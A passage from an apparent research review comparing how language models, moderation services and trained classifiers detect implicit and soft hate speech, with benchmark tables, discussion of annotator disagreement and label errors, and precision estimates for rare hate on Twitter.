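The second row is based on the research assistants' disagreements with each other. The 795 tweets came from the part of the corpus with implied statements, so they had already passed an assistant's check. A kappa of 0.55 for "not hate" implies that a second assistant would have rejected about 7% of such tweets, or roughly 55. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the agreement tests were typical of the whole corpus and that ChatGPT disputed exactly the tweets a second assistant would have rejected.

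Label errors could therefore explain anything from none to all of the tweets ChatGPT missed. Its true recall could also be lower than measured if some of the 636 labels it agreed with were wrong. This calculation does not cover false alarms.

### Whether lay raters miss coded hate

Defenders of the original labels can argue that the new raters missed what informed readers would have seen. Both studies used experienced Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 98%, but the original workers also read definitions and examples of implicit hate and had to pass a test that included identifying a target the text did not name. Huang and colleagues describe no such preparation. Some of the difference between the original labels and the new ratings may therefore come from instructions, much as definitions in a prompt changed how often some models flagged posts.

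The original instructions also required little evidence to label some content as implicitly hateful. Their example of an implicitly hateful tweet is "He Told The World: The Immortal Words of Adolf Hitler". This could be the title of a book or film, and a reader who sees nothing else may reasonably want more context. The annotators had been told how to label such a tweet, so calling it harmless is an error under the corpus's rules, even if it is a defensible answer to the question ChatGPT received.

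The reply is stronger if members of the targeted group recognise harm that outsiders overlook. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) tested this in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* with 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). They classed 113 of the ableist comments as implicit, such as patronising compliments. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models from 2024 to rate how toxic and ableist comments were on a scale of 1 to 10. The table gives the mean ratings.

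| Rater | Ableist comments, toxicity | Ableist comments, ableism | Other comments, ableism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Non-disabled people rated the toxicity of the ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did, which supports the view that outsiders underestimate this kind of harm. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude also gave lower ratings than disabled people did, mainly for the implicit comments. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

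When the question was about ableism, however, GPT-4, Claude and Llama rated the same comments at least as high as disabled people did. The models could evidently recognise the prejudice but did not treat it as equally toxic. A model that labels an implicitly hateful tweet "not hateful" may likewise have understood what it implies. The people received definitions of ableism and toxicity and the models did not, which may account for some of the difference. Claude and Llama also overrated ableism in the harmless comments. Claude gave an ableism rating of 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people gave it 1.33.

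*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) found no such gap between a model and the targeted group. The researchers compiled 110 disabled people's annotations of subtle ableism in short stories, then had more than 100 others compare these with GPT-4o's. Participants agreed equally with both sets but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and accessible. GPT-4o had also written the stories, however, so the study provides little evidence about posts by people who are trying to hide their meaning.

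Belonging to a targeted group does not guarantee a particular reading, either. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people each rated the harm in ten of 30 posts about immigration, religion and gender, which were written to sound like ordinary policy or cultural commentary. Half of the participants had direct experience of the relevant issue, such as being a migrant. They found the posts more relevant to their lives, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the others' (p = 0.61).

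Asking people to talk about their own experience before they rated the posts had a clearer effect. It raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale and lowered agreement, with Krippendorff's alpha falling from 0.111 to 0.066. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers had chosen posts that people were likely to read differently, so low agreement was expected. Some participants may also have rated the posts more harshly because they guessed the study's purpose.

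Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found similar disagreement within targeted groups. They asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities have partly reclaimed, 100 posts for each of three slurs. Alpha was 0.15 for a slur against gay people, 0.06 for one against Black people and 0.21 for one against women. The posts contain slurs, so they are not implicit hate, but readers still had to infer the writer's identity and intent from little context. The annotators were few and came from networks of AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities. Even so, the results make it doubtful that replacing lay raters with group members would give Latent Hatred a single correct set of labels.

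Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group is a poor substitute for asking people. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that models given such personas had biases that differed significantly from those of human annotators.

### Re-labelling posts where the model and the label disagree

Researchers who checked disputed labels in other datasets have often sided with the model. *Digital Guardians* (2025) did this for reader comments on German newspaper sites. GPT-4o labelled each comment in the test set three times, and the study used the majority label. Where that label differed from the existing one, three annotators re-labelled the comment without seeing either. They agreed with GPT-4o in about 64% of these cases. The number of comments labelled hateful rose from 329 to 401, or from 20.7% to 25.2% of the test set, so the original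 annotators had missed hate more often than they had wrongly labelled a comment hateful.

Hiding the labels makes this better evidence than Huang and colleagues' experiment, in which some raters saw ChatGPT's reasoning. But both studies re-labelled only the disputed posts and didn't look for posts on which the model and the label were both wrong. A changed label could therefore only move closer to the model's answer, so a model's score on a test set corrected this way will be too high.

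Trained classifiers are also tested against doubtful labels. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a classifier's predictions differed from 597 of 1,922 test labels in HateXplain. Two researchers reviewed these posts and found problems with 335 of the labels, or 56%. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and the line between "hate" and "offensive" was inconsistent. Counting the classifier as correct in all 335 cases would raise its accuracy from 69% to 86%, but this is an upper limit because its prediction may be wrong even where the label is doubtful.

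*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of annotator disagreement in HateXplain was about that line. Classifiers were more than 22 points less accurate on posts where annotators disagreed than on posts where they agreed. Training on the spread of votes instead of the majority label did not close the gap, and a model with a separate output for each annotator widened it to 28 points. Human annotators would also score lower on disputed posts. When three annotators split two to one, they match the majority label two-thirds of the time on average, compared with every time when they are unanimous. Lower accuracy on disputed posts is therefore weak evidence that a model has misunderstood them.

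*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to re-label training posts that seemed to cause a classifier's mistakes, and replacing the human label whenever the two differed, without a human check. The researchers had about 107,800 posts and considered human re-labelling impractical. This may remove real errors, but it also means using GPT-4o's label on exactly the posts where it is unclear which label is right.

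### Similar rankings with different thresholds

In Huang and colleagues' study, people had called the tweets hateful and ChatGPT had not. In more recent comparisons, models have more often called text hateful when people had not. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* compares a language model's labels with human ones on machine-written text. The model called 748 samples hateful that people had labelled harmless, and did the reverse for 270. Its recall was 91.8% and its precision 81.7%.

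Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separated a model's threshold from its ability to tell more hateful comments from less hateful ones. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, whose annotators answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Their statistical model describes how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the next milder one:

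log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k,

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, α is the rater's threshold and τ_k adjusts for the particular step on the answer scale. A rater with a low α flags comments readily.

The researchers first estimated θ and δ from human ratings. They then fitted thresholds for nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human rater. They labelled comments as hate speech even more readily than their other answers predicted. They were generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide, apparently because they interpreted those questions more literally.

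Yet models and people largely agreed on which comments were worse. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the models' ratings of up to 5,990 comments, its ranking correlated at 0.916 with the human one. Much of the disagreement about yes-or-no labels could therefore come from raters using different thresholds. Raising the models' thresholds would not correct all of it, because they also varied with the group being discussed. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall thresholds predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

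## Larger and newer models, on benchmarks and on platform posts

Many of the low scores described so far come from small or old models, and larger or newer ones may do better. Researchers can test this in several ways, which measure different things:

- Comparing two sizes of the same model measures the effect of scale.
- Comparing successive models from one company measures everything the company changed between them, including size, training text and safety training.
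- Comparing one base model before and after instruction tuning or safety tuning measures the effect of that tuning.

Many published comparisons do none of these, because they set a small open model against a large commercial one from another company.

### Size within one model family

In Kim and colleagues' test on Latent Hatred, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 36 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version when the prompt included no examples, but less than four points higher when it included two. On SBIC, the larger model's lead fell from 20 points to less than one. With only 1,000 posts per dataset, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points. The larger model's clearest advantage was therefore in giving usable answers without examples, and it is uncertain whether it was also better at recognizing implicit hate.

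In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a table of results for five language models, each tested inside the researchers' framework rather than alone. BERT handles the shallow posts by itself, so the framework calls the language model only about 0.7 times per post on average. Because of this, and because the models come from different companies, the table doesn't isolate the effect of size or generation.

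| Model inside the framework | SBIC, accuracy | SBIC, F1 | Latent Hatred, accuracy | Latent Hatred, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 69.0 | 61.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.4 | 72.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 69.6 | 71.5 |

On Latent Hatred, the small Qwen model did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which are generally much more capable. The differences among these models are small relative to the variation between runs, since accuracy with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs. GPT-4, the oldest of the five, was about five points ahead of the next best.

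GPT-4's lead may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues built the framework. They used GPT-4 for their main English experiments and DeepSeek-V3 for their Chinese ones, so their prompts may suit those models. DeepSeek-V3 came first on both Chinese datasets, and its accuracy on one of them was 91.3%, compared with 81.3% for GPT-4. The researchers attribute the pattern to each model's strength in one language. Under either explanation, the table doesn't rank the models by how well they detect implicit hate when prompted directly.

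### Successive generations

Newer models do not always score higher. In Nghiem and colleagues' zero-shot tests, GPT-5-chat did worse than the older GPT-4.1 at classifying tweets as implicit hate, explicit hate or harmless.

The results are better when the models only have to decide whether a tweet is hateful. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on Latent Hatred. The prompt contained no examples but listed the kinds of content to flag, such as attacks on protected groups and calls to exclude them.

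| Model, zero-shot | HateCheck, accuracy | Latent Hatred, accuracy | Latent Hatred, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.1 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| gpt-oss | 92.8 | 76.6 | 74.7 |

GPT-5-mini's macro-F1 is almost the same as the 80.0 that Kim and colleagues got from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and higher than their BERT's 77.5. The best fine-tuned embedding model scored 81.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss were three to four points below BERT. GPT-5-mini's score is the strongest evidence so far that a prompted model can match classifiers trained on Latent Hatred. GPT-5-mini was not OpenAI's largest model at the time.

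The comparison is inexact because Su and colleagues did not run trained classifiers on the same tweets. A RoBERTa model in a separate experiment by Kim and colleagues had 83.1% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 79.1, so GPT-5-mini would be slightly behind on one measure and slightly ahead on the other. Latent Hatred has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on its tweets and labels.

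It is also hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a macro-F1 of 70 on the same corpus, about ten points lower than GPT-5-mini, but its prompt had no definition of hate speech.

None of the studies discussed here tested a model released in 2026 on Latent Hatred. Those that used 2026 models tested them on news-site comments, general collections of social media posts, or HateCheck, whose sentences are mostly explicit.

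### Hate presented as reasonable argument

High scores on Latent Hatred do not guarantee that a model will detect subtler posts. Su and colleagues built their benchmark around what they call soft hate speech, which uses reasonable-sounding arguments to lead readers to blame or exclude a group. It has 4,745 posts at each of four levels:

- "hard" posts, which are real posts from earlier datasets and include both explicit and implicit hate
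- "soft" posts, which argue for the same hostile view in neutral language and name the group
- "vague group" posts, which replace the group's name with an indirect reference
- "vague hostility" posts, which also hide the hostility behind disclaimers and hints.

In one example, the hard post threatens to burn a woman's headscarf. The soft version says that public institutions often ban religious clothing and that secular countries have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. The vaguest version mentions only "certain religious garments" and hints that there may be a good reason for the bans.

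The table gives recall, the percentage of posts that each system flagged. The models in the first six rows received a prompt without examples. The next three are moderation models, which companies train specifically to detect harmful content, and the two after that are older fine-tuned classifiers.

| System | Hard | Soft | Vague group | Vague hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
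| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.8 | 64.6 | 40.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.5 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| HateBERT | 77.9 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
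| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Average of all 12 systems tested | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

Average recall fell at every level, much as it did for older models on posts with higher ImpScore ratings. The drop from hard to soft posts is probably exaggerated, because Su and colleagues kept only hard posts that most of 11 detectors had flagged and discarded soft posts that two other hate classifiers flagged. Six of the 11 detectors are also in the table.

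Some of the posts counted as misses may not convey a hostile view. Three trained annotators checked 500 examples from each soft level, and at least two of them could infer a hostile view in 85% of the soft posts, 76% of the vague-group posts and 64% of the vague-hostility posts. If every post GPT-5-mini flagged would pass this check, it found about 83%, 65% and 78% of the posts that would pass at each level. Those figures are upper limits, but they suggest that its 49.8% recall on the vague-hostility posts, the vaguest level, understates its ability.

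The benchmark also includes groups that hate speech rules do not usually protect, such as elites. GPT-5-mini flagged 85% of soft posts about gay and lesbian people but only 20% of those about elites. Many moderators would not consider criticism of elites hate speech. Su and colleagues describe soft hate as superficially compliant with platform policies, so a platform might choose to leave some of these posts up.

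Every post in the table is meant to be hateful, so the table can't measure false alarms. Gemma 3 4B's high recall could mean that it recognizes soft hate well or that it flags almost any discussion of a minority. A second test, run on three larger models, included harmless posts that use the same style of argument but reach a friendly conclusion, for example that a group should be welcomed. Accuracy was 72.6% for GPT-5-mini, 62.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 55.1% for gpt-oss.

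If half of the posts in that test were hateful, the published accuracy and macro-F1 are consistent with each model having almost the same recall there as on vague hostility. They also imply that GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless posts and the other two less than 1%. These models therefore flagged too little, whereas Llama 2 and Mixtral flagged too much on Latent Hatred. A lower threshold might catch some of the missed posts, but harmless posts that openly favour a group are easier to recognise than neutral ones.

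Su and colleagues also tested whether models miss soft hate because they fail to infer what a post leaves unstated. They gave three small models the unstated premise of each post, such as the claim that a group harms the community. Qwen3 4B's recall on the vague-hostility posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4% with the premise, and to 94.2% when the prompt also included the general rule behind the argument, such as that anything harmful should be controlled. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to work out the missing steps.

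The result fits that explanation, but the added premise is often openly hostile, so a model could flag the premise without connecting it to the post. The experiment included no harmless posts with premises attached, so it does not show whether the extra text helped the models tell hateful arguments from harmless ones.

### The same model before and after tuning

None of the studies discussed here isolated the effect of instruction tuning on implicit hate detection. That would require comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same posts and with the same prompt. The prompt would need to include examples, because untuned models follow instructions poorly.

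The closest comparison in Su and colleagues' results is between Qwen3 4B and Qwen3Guard 4B, a moderation model that Alibaba developed from the Qwen3 family. Qwen3Guard flagged far fewer hard and soft posts than Qwen3, but more at the two vaguer levels. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because Qwen3 received the researchers' prompt while Qwen3Guard applied its own built-in categories.

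Safety tuning might make detection worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied models further trained to follow human values. These models appeared unbiased when asked directly about race but showed more stereotyping than untuned models in word-association tasks. In ambiguous contexts, the early layers of the tuned models did not represent race, unlike those of the untuned models. The researchers suggest that this is why the tuned models' safeguards failed to activate. Making the models more aware of race reduced the bias.

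If the same thing happened when a model read a coded post, it might miss a hint about race that an untuned model would pick up. Sun and colleagues measured the models' own stereotypes and did not test hate speech detection, so this is only a hypothesis. Safety tuning can also lower scores by making models refuse to answer.

### Disagreement between systems

A platform's choice of model can matter more than the model's size or age. GPT-5-mini flagged 70.4% of the soft posts and DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 35.7%, so their labels differed on at least 34.7% of the posts, or about 1,650. The figure is higher if DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged any posts that GPT-5-mini missed.

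Other researchers describe the same problem. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that language models often disagree markedly about the same content and do not apply a single, stable notion of hate speech. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested four models and found that some disagreed with human labels much more often than others. The study had the models answer as people with different personality types, so not all of the mismatch reflects their usual behaviour. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports a substantial performance gap between open and commercial moderation models, and limited ability to detect nuanced hate speech and implicit bias about race or gender.

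Many platforms buy moderation services from companies such as OpenAI and Amazon, which score each post for different kinds of harm. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services with five million queries based on four datasets. All five missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also too often flagged counter-speech (posts that challenge hate), reclaimed slurs, and posts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

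Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate. This identity-term bias could explain both kinds of error, since a hateful post can avoid the group's name. These services differ from prompted chat models, but platforms that use them face a similar choice of threshold. The researchers recommend that the companies give customers better guidance on setting the threshold.

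### Why precision falls when hate is rare

Even a detector that does well on a benchmark can be unusable on a platform, because most posts there are harmless. Precision depends on recall, on the false positive rate (the share of harmless posts that the detector wrongly flags) and on prevalence (the share of all posts that are hateful):

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

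With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5 had a recall of about 0.72 and a false positive rate of about 0.26 on Latent Hatred. On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, its precision is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.26), or about 0.73. Precision is much lower at the same rates if only 1% of posts are hateful. Out of 10,000 posts, the model would flag 72 of the 100 hateful ones and 2,574 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision would be 72 / 2,646, or about 0.03.

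The table shows the precision of a detector with a recall of 0.72 at three false positive rates. The last row uses the prevalence from a recent Twitter study, described below.

| Share of posts that are hateful | 26% of harmless posts flagged | 5% flagged | 1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 94% | 99% |
| 10% | 24% | 62% | 89% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 13% | 42% |
| 0.29% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 17% |

The false positive rate on a platform would probably be lower than 26%, because most harmless posts there are easier to recognise than those in Latent Hatred. But at a prevalence of 0.29%, a detector with a recall of 0.72 would have to flag at most about one in 480 harmless posts (0.2%) for half of its flags to be correct.

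### GPT-5.1 on a day of tweets

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, measured detection on data where hate speech was as rare as it is on the platform. They drew a random sample of 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages from all public tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. Of the 240,000 tweets, 706 (0.29%) were hateful.

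The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech that included "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, and instructed it not to flag tweets that were merely offensive or political. They gave it no examples. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision, so most of the tweets it flagged were not hate speech. A missing definition is therefore unlikely to explain the low precision. The researchers plotted precision and recall for each language but did not tabulate the figures.

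The study does not show how well GPT-5.1 detects implicit hate. Its annotators separated violent from non-violent hate, and both groups can include direct and indirect attacks. A model could find most of the openly hateful tweets but miss most of the coded ones, and its overall recall would not show this.

Tonneau and colleagues also tested existing trained classifiers and Perspective API without further training. These systems give each tweet a score, so the researchers could calculate average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. On these samples, a random ranking would get about 0.003 and a perfect one 1. Perspective API scored highest in all eight languages.

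| Language | Average precision of the best trained detector |
|---|---|
| French | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.21 |
| German | 0.12 |
| English | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.02 |

All of these scores are better than chance but far too low for automatic removal. Perspective API's first place is weak evidence that it can detect implicit hate, since it did poorly on Latent Hatred in 2021. Fine-tuned classifiers that reach a macro-F1 near 80 on their own benchmark may do much worse on ordinary tweets, so their benchmark lead over prompted models doesn't show which would work better on a platform.

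Offensive language caused many of the false alarms. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best trained detectors scored highest, 38% on average were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it, or that would be hateful only in a particular context.

Some apparent false alarms may be labelling errors. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50. One of the researchers rechecked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, but not those that all three had labelled harmless. Because hate is so rare, the true number of hateful tweets would be twice the labelled number if annotators had missed hate in 0.3% of the tweets they labelled harmless. Annotators are most likely to miss coded hate, which is easy to overlook in a single tweet.

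The trained detectors were more useful for choosing which tweets people should review. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers who read only those would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 if they read tweets at random. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that the number of moderators Twitter reported having could have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages, if they had chosen tweets to review using such scores and how much attention each tweet was getting.

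A prompted model could check the highest-scoring tweets before people do, which would take much less computing time than running it on every tweet. In Wang and colleagues' tests on SBIC, a small BERT-based classifier took 0.05 seconds per post, their framework took 1.84 seconds and DuPL took 6.40 seconds. The full day of Twitter data contained 375 million tweets and retweets. At 1.84 seconds each, a platform would have to process about 8,000 of them at once, around the clock, to keep up. In a two-step system, however, the prompted model would never receive a coded post to which the faster detector had given a low score.
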